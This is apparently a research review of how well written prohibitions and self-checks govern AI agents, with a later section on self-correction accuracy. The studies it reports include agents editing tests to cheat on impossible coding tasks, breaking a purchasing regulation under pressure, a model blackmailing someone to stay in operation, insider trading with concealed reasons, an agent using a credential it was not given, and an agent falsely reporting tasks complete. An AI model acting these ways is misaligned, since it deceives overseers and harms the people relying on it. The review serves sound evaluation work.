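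Long runs also give an agent more chances to break a rule, so a compliance rate that would be excellent for single responses can be poor for an agent. If the agent obeys with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent opportunities, the chance that it never breaks the rule is $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and 100 opportunities, that is only 37%. For a 99% chance of a run without a violation, $p$ has to be 0.9999. Real opportunities are seldom independent, because an agent that obeys once will probably obey again in similar circumstances, so runs without a violation should be more common than the formula predicts.

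### Coding tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. An agent that follows the description must fail the tests, so every pass involves cheating. The benchmark has 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real multi-file projects, each in two versions.

On one version of the short problems, the researchers compared four prompts that all contained the ban "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated on more than 85% of tasks. The strictest prompt also told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass one. With this prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of tasks and o3 on 33%. Scores on the original, solvable tasks did not differ significantly between prompts.

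All four prompts banned modifying tests, so the experiment can't show what effect that ban had. It does show that the ban alone didn't stop most of the cheating. The strictest prompt forbade the aim instead of just one method, and also gave the model something else to do, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Stricter wording helped much less on the larger projects. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of them with a loose prompt and 54% with a strict one, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 55% and 50%. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. In the main runs, an agent that pointed out the flaw still had to carry on, so it couldn't fully obey the instruction to stop. Some of the drop may be due to shorter runs, because an agent that ends its run early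 has fewer chances to cheat.

The models also differed in how they cheated. On these projects, more than 79% of the Claude models' cheating consisted of editing the tests, which the prompt had expressly forbidden. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, many of which weren't named in the ban. Making the test files read-only therefore worked well against Opus 4.1 but left other methods open. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on solvable tasks.

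*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives newer rates for impossible tasks, with and without a prompt against cheating:

| Task and model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's screen, Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
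| Using a computer's screen, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Three of the rates fell and one rose. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with forty attempts each. If there were forty, the larger drop in the coding rates was from 15 cases to 8, which could be due to chance.

A narrowly worded ban can also fail without anyone breaking it. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic on a customer-service test in which the model found permitted steps that led to a change the policy was meant to prevent. The benchmark scored this as a failure, but Anthropic's announcement of the model praised it as creative problem solving, though the company that wrote the policy might disagree. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic added that the policy was intended to prevent any path to the change.

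### When obeying the rule has a cost

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, measured how much a rule's wording and the pressure to break it affect whether agents follow it. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. A regulation in the system prompt called for suppliers with an environmental certificate for purchases above 1,000 dollars. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars and the cheapest uncertified one 2,800. Each model handled the purchase request 25 times under each condition.

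The table shows compliance for six of the twelve models. In the last column, the prompt stated the regulation as a fact and mentioned a small fine, and the user was in a hurry. The system prompt also told the model to follow all laws "regardless of user request".

| Model | Rule as a command | Command and small fine | Rule as a fact | Deadline, with "regardless of user request" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
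| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 8% |

With a plain command and no other pressure, ten of the twelve models always complied. Several complied less often when told about an unlikely audit and a fine of 2,400 dollars. The fine equals the price difference between the two cheapest suppliers, so a buyer who treats it as just another cost can expect to save money by breaking the rule, because the audit is unlikely.

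Without the added instruction, a deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in every model. Okamoto and colleagues call this a universal vulnerability, but some models had little compliance left to lose. In the same set-up with no deadline, Grok was already at 8% and Gemini at 10%. The instruction to obey the law helped all twelve models, though very unevenly. Across nine kinds of pressure, its average benefit ranged from 7 points for GLM to 76 for Grok. (A single cell's 95% confidence interval is about 20 points wide, so small differences in the table mean little.)

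The model's explanation mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 violations. The models had mostly weighed the rule against the savings or the deadline and recommended the cheaper supplier anyway. A reminder would probably do little in such cases, though it might help an agent that has lost track of a rule.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested more serious conflicts, including one in which an agent could blackmail someone to stay in operation. Explicit bans reduced harmful acts but didn't end them. Okamoto and colleagues found something similar in an earlier experiment, where GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure from its manager. The model traded illegally on inside information and hid its reasons, and even strong prohibitions in the system prompt only made the deception less frequent.

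*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario with newer models, which cleanly refused under ordinary prompting, so there was no harmful behaviour for an added instruction to reduce. Each reasoning model was run only three times, and a model that blackmailed half the time would still pass all three runs one time in eight. The published scenario may also have been in the models' training data, and the paper calls for harder, less public scenarios.

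A test of a prohibition needs a real conflict between the agent's goals and those of the people involved. In one *Propensity Inference* (2026) environment about buying computer chips, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost never took unsanctioned actions without such a conflict. A ban tested under those conditions would have appeared to work perfectly because there was almost nothing for it to prevent.

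Telling a model which instruction takes precedence doesn't always make it follow that instruction either. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a file of procedures that contradicted their stored memory of the user, and added a line to the system prompt saying the file took absolute precedence. With that line, GPT-OSS followed the file in 97–100% of runs. The small Llama-3.1-8B followed it in only 41% of runs on factual conflicts and 36% on procedural ones, no more often than without the line.

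### One rules file and four coding agents

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a rules file controls a coding agent or is only advisory. The file had 278 words and set rules on matters such as passwords, money and the scope of each task. Four agents worked on small projects with three steps each. They did each project once with the file, once without it, and once with a neutral file of nearly the same length. Claude Code did twenty projects and the others about twelve. Dhuri turned off the prompts through which a user normally approves an agent's actions, and scored the code with tests that the agents couldn't see.

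The automatic checks flagged 31 possible breaches of the coding rules, but all 31 proved to be false alarms. Every agent had complied with the checked rules in every condition, including those that had never seen them, so the file had nothing to correct. It did affect how well one agent did the tasks:

| Agent | Tests passed, no file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
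| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Two of the rules clashed. One required a key on any request a user might send twice, to prevent the program from acting on it twice. Another required the agent to implement exactly what each task asked and nothing more. Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, applied the first rule too widely by requiring the key where the task hadn't asked for it, and the hidden tests failed because they didn't supply one. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete while passing fewer than half of the hidden tests. Its reading of the rules was defensible, since the file also required the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous.

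For the security part, Dhuri gave three of the agents tasks in which they could take a forbidden action, such as sending a request to a service that the instructions had marked as off limits. The rules file for these tasks contained one extra rule about the relevant boundary. At three of the four boundaries, a *gate*, a program that doesn't use a model, stood between the agent and the service. It blocked and recorded every request on a fixed list.

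Agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all. With the neutral file there was no gate, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Dhuri had planned to also run the other two conditions without a gate, but a mistake in the script left those runs out. The study therefore can't show whether the file changes how often agents make forbidden requests when no gate blocks them.

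One result suggests that a specific ban worked. On some tasks, the project contained an access credential that the agent didn't need, and the rules file said never to use a credential the agent hadn't received for the task. OpenCode used that credential to reach the service in 5 of 5 runs with neither file, 4 of 5 with the neutral file and none with the rules file, though the gate blocked one attempt with the rules file. The result with the neutral file makes it unlikely that just any extra text would have had the same effect. If the blocked attempt is counted, OpenCode tried to use the credential in 5 of 5 runs with neither file and 1 of 5 with the rules file, a difference that chance alone would produce about 5% of the time. Dhuri noticed this difference among many secondary measures, so it needs a larger test.

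### Whether compliance fades during a session

Dhuri also checked whether the effect of the rules faded over the three steps of each project. With the rules file, new flags per 100 added lines of code rose by 2.18 from the first step to the third, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 4.96. This result is inconclusive because the interval includes zero, and the flags were also unreliable, since all those on the finished code were false alarms. The share of steps with no new flag barely changed, from 89% to 90%. Dhuri planned but never ran a version that repeated the rules at every step.

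Damon McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) gives better evidence of fading. In 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, the odds that the agent followed a target instruction fell as it wrote more functions. McMillan thought of the question only after seeing the pattern in the data, so the result is exploratory. Later functions may also differ from earlier ones in ways that make the instruction harder to follow. An experiment that repeated the instruction midway through a randomly chosen half of its sessions would help separate these explanations.

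### Turning written rules into outside checks

A program can enforce some rules from outside the model. In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) used language models to convert the rules in an agent's instruction file into 788 checks across twelve software projects. Some checks block a forbidden command before it runs. Others examine the code and report a violation to the agent, which can then fix it. GPT-5.2 attempted 300 repair tasks with the rules file alone, with a second model as a critic, and with the checks. The critic and the checks could each send the work back up to five times.

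| What the agent had | No violations at the end | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file alone | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rules file and a critic model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Rules file and outside checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The comparison between 67.0% and 88.3% favours the checks, because the same checks that guided the agent also decided whether it had complied. The checks were also sometimes wrong. People who reviewed a sample of the violations the checks had found in the projects' existing code agreed with about 83% of them. The share of working repairs is a fairer measure because independent tests determined it. Of the repairs that only one agent completed, the agent with the checks completed 22 and the agent with only the file completed 9 (p = 0.031).

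The critic's 50.3% may not be comparable with the other two rates. Sharma reports it as the result of the outside checks, but the critic's own verdict on the same code has the same figures (151 of 300 results clean and an average of 1.01 complaints). If the critic's verdict was reported in both places by mistake, the paper gives no evidence that the critic made compliance worse. By the critic's standard, code written with its help was clean more often than code written with the file alone (50.3% against 29.2%).

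### Which written rules a setting can enforce

Converting rules into code takes work, but many agents already have controls that don't require it. Claude Code has a "deny" setting that blocks chosen commands and an "ask" setting that requires a person to approve them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared these controls with the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule without blocking many safe actions.

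| Written rule | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run rails credentials | Yes | "Deny" can block that command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | "Ask" can require approval each time |
| Never commit secrets or tokens | No | The settings can't read what a commit contains |
| Run npm publish only when cutting a release | No | The settings can't tell whether this is a release |

By this standard, 4.4% of the rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7%). Looser standards gave 14–17%. The strict figure counts partial protection as none, so a team willing to block its agents from all publishing, and have a person publish instead, could enforce more than 4.4% of its rules. Yan's search also missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and the study doesn't measure how often agents obey the rules that have no match.

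A model's rough sorting, which nobody checked by hand, suggests that extra code could test another 51% of the rules. About 21% would need open-ended judgement, and 11% depend on information that the software can't access. A rule's wording gives a developer little help in telling which group it belongs to. The model found a match for 23% of rules beginning with "never" and 19% of those with "do not", a difference well within the margin of error.

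These figures support written bans, since no built-in setting covers most of what developers want to forbid. Dhuri points out that a gate, too, stops only the requests that someone thought to list. Written rules can also have large effects. In a result Yan cites, removing one sentence about a task's scope raised an agent's out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%.

Relying on prohibitions is risky because the same ban can work almost perfectly on one model and hardly at all on another, as the purchasing rule did, and nothing alerts the developer when a ban fails. Dhuri therefore recommends using the file to tell an agent what its developer wants and a gate to enforce the boundaries. This seems right where a single breach would do serious damage. A ban on a comment style can reasonably stay in the file as advice, because a reviewer can fix a lapse in seconds.

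Anthropic takes the same position on its own sample instructions for agents that handle money. The instructions tell Claude never to send or release a payment, even when a person says they have approved it. The guide says this text "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and advises having a person approve each call to any tool that can move money. An agent that must never make payments should not have such a tool.

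The ban and the control can conflict. If an agent's only payment tool waits for a person's approval, Claude has to call the tool before that person sees the request, and the sample text forbids that call. Anthropic's solution is a separate tool that queues a payment for a person to release. No setting could easily replace other parts of the text, such as the rule that Claude may say a check was done only if a tool result showed it before Claude acted.

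The agent reviewing the memo also needs some prohibitions enforced by its tools and others left to its judgment. An email tool that accepts only the writer's address would enforce "Do not send the review to anyone but me", even if the agent tried to send it elsewhere late in the task. If the writer also wanted the review to leave out confidential details about staff, the agent would still have to judge which details were confidential.

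## When a self-check corrects an answer and when it spoils one

The self-check at the end of the memo prompt might lead the model to correct a wrong figure or to replace a right figure with a wrong one. The check is worth having only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

Researchers test intrinsic self-correction (revision without outside feedback) in two forms. In the two-step form, the model answers a question, sees the question and its answer again, and writes a final answer. In the three-step form, the model answers, writes a critique of the faults in its answer, and revises with that critique in its context. Most experiments send each step as a separate message, so their results apply most directly to programs that send a draft back to the model. The memo prompt instead asks for everything in one response.

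### The condition for a gain

Suppose that a share $a$ of the first answers is right. The check corrects a share $r$ of the wrong answers (the *repair rate*) and spoils a share $b$ of the right ones (the *damage rate*). The new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)\,r$$

The first term counts the right answers that stay right, and the second counts the wrong answers that the check repairs. Subtracting $a$ leaves a change of $(1-a)r - ab$, which is positive only when

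$$a < \frac{r}{r+b}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. A model that already scores higher than this loses accuracy by checking.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report how many answers changed in each direction, so the formula can be worked out for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three of their tests:

| Test | First accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even |
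|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 12% | 77% | 14% |

A logic formula consists of clauses such as "x1 or not x2", and the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions.

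On the formulas, Haiku repaired 42 of 57 wrong answers and spoiled none of the 177 right ones, so the check would have helped whatever the first accuracy. On BBEH, the repair rate was 12.75/65 = 0.196 and the damage rate 13.25/35 = 0.379, which puts the break-even accuracy at 0.196/0.575, or about 0.34. Haiku's first accuracy was 0.35, just above that, and the check cost it half a point. (With 400 questions, that is 51 answers gained and 53 lost, so in practice it was a tie.)

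On HLE, Haiku overturned 77% of its right answers and still gained 2.5 points, because it had few right answers to lose. A model that replaced every answer with a random guess among five options would have a repair rate of 20% and a damage rate of 80%. Its break-even accuracy would be 20%, so any score below that would rise. A gain on a very hard multiple-choice test therefore doesn't prove that the model found its errors.

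When a model is already accurate, a self-check that spoils right answers does much more harm. If a model is right 95% of the time and the check corrects half of its errors, the check lowers accuracy if it spoils more than 2.6% of the right answers.

### How the dispute began

In 2023, self-checks seemed to help with most tasks but not with maths. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it, for up to four rounds. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained about 20 points on average across seven tasks, including writing dialogue and making code run faster. On school maths problems, they gained between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT said that everything looked good for 94% of the maths solutions, although about a quarter of them were wrong.

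The 20-point average mixes different kinds of score. For dialogue, judges chose between the first and the revised reply, and GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% to 25.4%. Madaan and colleagues count this as a gain of 49.2 points, but revisions that were no better would have won half the time, so the gain over an even split was about 25 points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that this kind of self-correction lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. Some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues tested the three-step form with and without that help on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

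| Model and test | First answer | After one check | After two checks | Checks that stop at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

In the last column, the model never revised a right answer, so the damage rate was zero and every repair counted as a gain. Some of those repairs may have been lucky guesses. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a model that guessed another option each time it was wrong would gain about 12 points in two rounds, compared with the 13.9 points GPT-3.5 gained.

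The GPT-4 rows use only 200 questions each, so a 4-point drop is eight questions. The GPT-3.5 rows use more than 1,200 each, and chance can't explain a fall from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wording might explain part of that fall, because one of the prompts included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. But Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo, and accuracy still fell by 0.5 to 9.5 points.

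Huang and colleagues also reran a task that asks the model to write a text containing 20–30 given concepts, on which *Self-Refine* had reported a large gain. The original first prompt hadn't made clear that the text must contain all of them, and the later feedback pointed out the missing ones. This feedback raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44% to 67%, mostly by supplying an instruction that belonged in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% without a self-check and fell to 75.1% with one.

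In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field and found the same two faults, reliance on answer keys and weak first prompts, in several prominent studies. They concluded that no major study had fairly shown a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. They argued that a fair test gives the first prompt as much information as the check. To show that checking beats other methods, a researcher must also compare it with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation.

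Kamoi and colleagues made an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a model has to name politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each person's birthplace separately. Models could also revise well when they had reliable outside feedback, so Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models are weaker at finding errors than at fixing them.

### Five newer models on seven test sets

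Stav and colleagues chose tasks where they expected a self-check to help. They used the three-step form for BBEH and HLE and the two-step form for the rest, always at temperature zero. Each table cell shows the score before and after the check, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain. Scores are percentages, except for Codenames, which is scored out of 3. For Wordle, the percentage is of the highest possible score.

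| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
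| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 1.8 → 0.3 | 30.7 → 36.5* | 3.9 → 6.0 | 8.8 → 27.5* | 42.3 → 43.7 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7* | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29* | 1.89 → 2.07* |

(The last column combines two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the formulas, BBEH and Codenames, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the others.)

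Scores rose in 31 of the 35 cells, and 19 of those increases were significant. These results are much better than those Huang and colleagues found, and the results on the formulas are the most convincing. Finding values that satisfy forty clauses is hard, but checking them is straightforward. No model spoiled more than 2.1% of all its answers on the formulas.

The BBEH gains are harder to interpret because the prompts repeat a fault that Kamoi and colleagues had described. The first prompt calls the model a "precise short-answer engine" and asks for the exact answer. Only the revision prompt adds, "You may think step by step". Stav and colleagues say they checked that the revision prompt gave no new information about the task, but permission to reason could raise accuracy even if the model made no use of its earlier answer. A fair control would put the same sentence in the first prompt. The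 HLE prompts avoid this problem because both ask for step-by-step reasoning, but most of the models' initial accuracy on HLE was below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of BBEH's 23 tasks for how easily someone could verify an answer. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to have a larger average gain from checking (rank correlation 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Movie recommendation, rated 8 out of 100, lost 4.3 points, and a puzzle about who is lying, rated 62, gained 13.4.

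The correlation between the gain and how much reasoning a task needs was 0.54. The step-by-step sentence could easily explain this, since it would help most on tasks that need the most reasoning. The correlation with verifiability is harder to explain that way, so it is better evidence that the checking itself had an effect. But that correlation ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Haiku, and the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, which had a verifiability rating of only 36.

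Haiku's Codenames result shows how a check can go wrong when there is no single right answer. The model sees six words and gives a one-word clue that should lead a guesser to three of them. Each right guess earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. The check let Haiku keep or replace each clue, and it replaced 98.7% of them. The test therefore mostly compared Haiku's first clues with its second, and the second were worse. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning sign, but it is a weak one, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved.

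Small differences in the game scores may be noise. Mistral's Wordle score fell even though the check changed 0.0% of its guesses, so something other than the check must have caused the drop.

### Low first scores can exaggerate the benefit

The largest gains in two other recent studies also started from surprisingly low scores. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven correction methods on its CorrectBench benchmark. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the *Self-Refine* method raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing should score 25%. The lower starting score suggests that the models often failed to give a usable first answer, which a second pass could fix without any insight into the science. On the other datasets, *Self-Refine* gained between 1.1 and 8.2 points. Another intrinsic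 method, Reflexion without outside tools, lost 18.8 points on GSM8K.

Tie and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones with Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers questions that test its answer. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, it repaired 52.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. At these rates, the check raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below 88.6%, and Claude's was 88.3%. The answers in this experiment came from several models, but if the same rates held for Claude's own answers, the check would have gained about 0.2 points, although Tie and colleagues present the trade-off as excellent. On GPQA, Claude repaired only 31.6% of wrong answers and spoiled 8.1% of right ones, but the same calculation gives a gain of about 19 points because its initial accuracy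 was 32.3%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, on yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and on questions about cause and correlation. A self-check lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. Two Llama models illustrate how much depends on the starting point:

| Model and test | First accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even | Change in points |
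|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger one spoiled far fewer of its right answers. Its accuracy still fell, because it had started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones.

The smaller model's starting accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low, though. Tie and colleagues measured 81.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on a sample of the same maths problems. If the model had started there with the same repair and damage rates, the check would have lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. Those rates would probably differ, since the model would be making different errors at 81.6%, but a check is unlikely to produce a 25-point gain on a prompt that already works.

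A score can stay the same because the self-check changed no answers. In Zhang's data, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after the check, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The software kept the first answer unless the model's output explicitly called for a change. On BoolQ, Zhang also tested five wordings of the check on 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least.

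A program could also decide for each answer whether to run the check. Zhang trained classifiers to make this decision from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but checking only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. With another model, using the classifier prevented a gain of nearly 28 points. Zhang labels these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every classifier was tuned and tested on different questions.

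### What happens when the check runs again

If one check helps, a developer might run several. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what to expect if the repair and damage rates stay the same in every round. In the notation used above, the accuracy after $t$ checks is

$$a_t = L - (1-r-b)^t\,(L - a_0), \qquad L = \frac{r}{r+b}$$

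The limit $L$ equals the break-even accuracy. Repeated checks move accuracy towards $L$ from above or below, whatever the starting accuracy. With the rates from the first Llama row, accuracy would rise from 17% to 43%, 55% and then 60% on its way to 65%, so the first check would bring more than half of the total gain.

Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict a curve. It closely matched the results of five real rounds in tests with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets. Older results also fit the pattern. In *Self-Refine*, scores on the concept-writing task rose by 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points in successive rounds, with each gain roughly half the previous one.

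The formula's weak point is its assumption that the rates are constant. Suppose a check always repairs half of the wrong answers and can never repair the other half, which are too hard for the model. The first round then repairs half of the wrong answers and the second repairs none, while the formula predicts that the second round will repair half of those left.

Something similar happens when the software always picks the most likely token. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) told models to copy their solution unchanged if they found nothing to correct. In 49% of cases, the first revision was an exact copy. With this setting, the same input always gives the same output, so every further check would return the same copy. Yang and colleagues sampled answers at random, so the answer could change in any round.

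### Another attempt for the same cost

A check takes time and tokens that could pay for a fresh attempt at the question. For a two-step check, the equivalent is one more attempt, and by itself that gains nothing. If the model is right with probability $p$ and the software tosses a coin whenever two attempts disagree, the result is right with probability

$$p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = p$$

So a two-step check that helps at all is better than a second attempt, unless there is a way to tell which attempt is better. A short program can do this for logic formulas. If Haiku's attempts were independent and each right 75.6% of the time, at least one of two would be right about 94% of the time. The self-check reached 93.6%. Real attempts would probably do somewhat worse than 94%, because a model tends to fail on the same hard formulas, so the self-check compares well even with two attempts and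 a program to choose between them.

A three-step self-check takes roughly as much computation as answering the question three times and taking a majority vote. Huang and colleagues found that a vote among three answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%. One self-check, which also takes three calls, lowered the accuracy of a slightly later version of the model from 75.9% to 75.1%. They also tested a debate in which copies of the model criticised one another's answers. With nine responses in total, the debate reached 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine answers reached 88.2%.

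Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made the comparison more exact by counting every token each method generated and comparing the method with voting that used the same number of tokens. The models were small versions of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), and the tests were two sets of 150 maths problems. Across 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting. In ten, the method was reliably worse, though only two of those results hold up after correcting for the number of comparisons. Methods in which the model inspected its own output scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons. At 7 billion parameters, *Self-Refine* and a version of Reflexion that always retried were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind voting.

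Ordinary Reflexion retries only when the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers right, so Reflexion never retried. It scored well for its cost because it made only one attempt at each question.

Combining revision with new attempts seems to work about as well as voting on some tests. Bilal and colleagues revised each attempt until the text stopped changing, then used the remaining compute for new attempts. In the main experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter maths model, this matched voting on three of five sets of competition problems and lost by up to 7.3 points on the other two. Revision alone added 0.5 to 2.4 points. The combined method was faster than voting, with a median of 78.5 seconds per question against 176.5, because the software can process unchanged text in parallel.

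For maths problems and small models, more attempts are usually a better use of compute than a self-check. The question is still open for large current models, because Stav and colleagues didn't compare their checks with repeated attempts, and neither Mirzaei nor Bilal and colleagues tested a model above 9 billion parameters.

Voting also needs short answers that a program can count, and no two reviews of a memo will be identical. The model could instead write three reviews and pick the best, but then it has to judge its own work again. In Mirzaei's tests, the smallest model did 8.0 and 11.3 points worse when it picked the best of eight answers than when the same eight were put to a vote. At 7 billion parameters, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, no longer distinguishable from zero.

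The check in the memo prompt is easy because the model compares figures with the memo and can take them one at a time, as with the politicians in Kamoi's example. It is much harder to verify whether the review judges the memo fairly. If 30% of first drafts contain an invented figure and the check repairs 40% of those, it corrects more drafts than it spoils as long as it introduces an error into fewer than 17% of the clean ones. A writer can measure both rates by saving each draft and the final review and marking them separately.

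## What a self-check should ask, and whether reasoning models need one

The instruction "Check your draft against the memo and correct any errors" leaves the model to decide what counts as an error and how thoroughly to look for one. A more detailed check specifies some of this.

| Design | What it could look like for the memo review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General request | "Double-check your review" | The model may reread the draft and approve it |
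| Specific questions | "Which sentence of the memo gives this figure?" | It misses errors that nobody thought to ask about |
| Rubric | Written criteria for a fair review, scored one by one | The model may score its own work too generously |
| Separate call | A new conversation that contains the memo and the draft | It costs more, and the draft can still mislead the checker |
| Tests or sources | A program that looks up every figure in the memo | It covers only what a program can look up |

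### Chain-of-Verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) replaced the general request with many small questions. Their example is a query for politicians born in New York City.

1. The model writes a draft, which wrongly lists Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes a question about each fact in the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
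3. It answers the questions (Chicago for Clinton, Boston for Bloomberg).
4. It writes a final list that takes these answers into account, and both names disappear.

The method works because a model can get a fact wrong in a long list but right when asked about it alone. When Llama 65B, an open model, listed people with a given profession and birthplace, about 17% of the names were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names.

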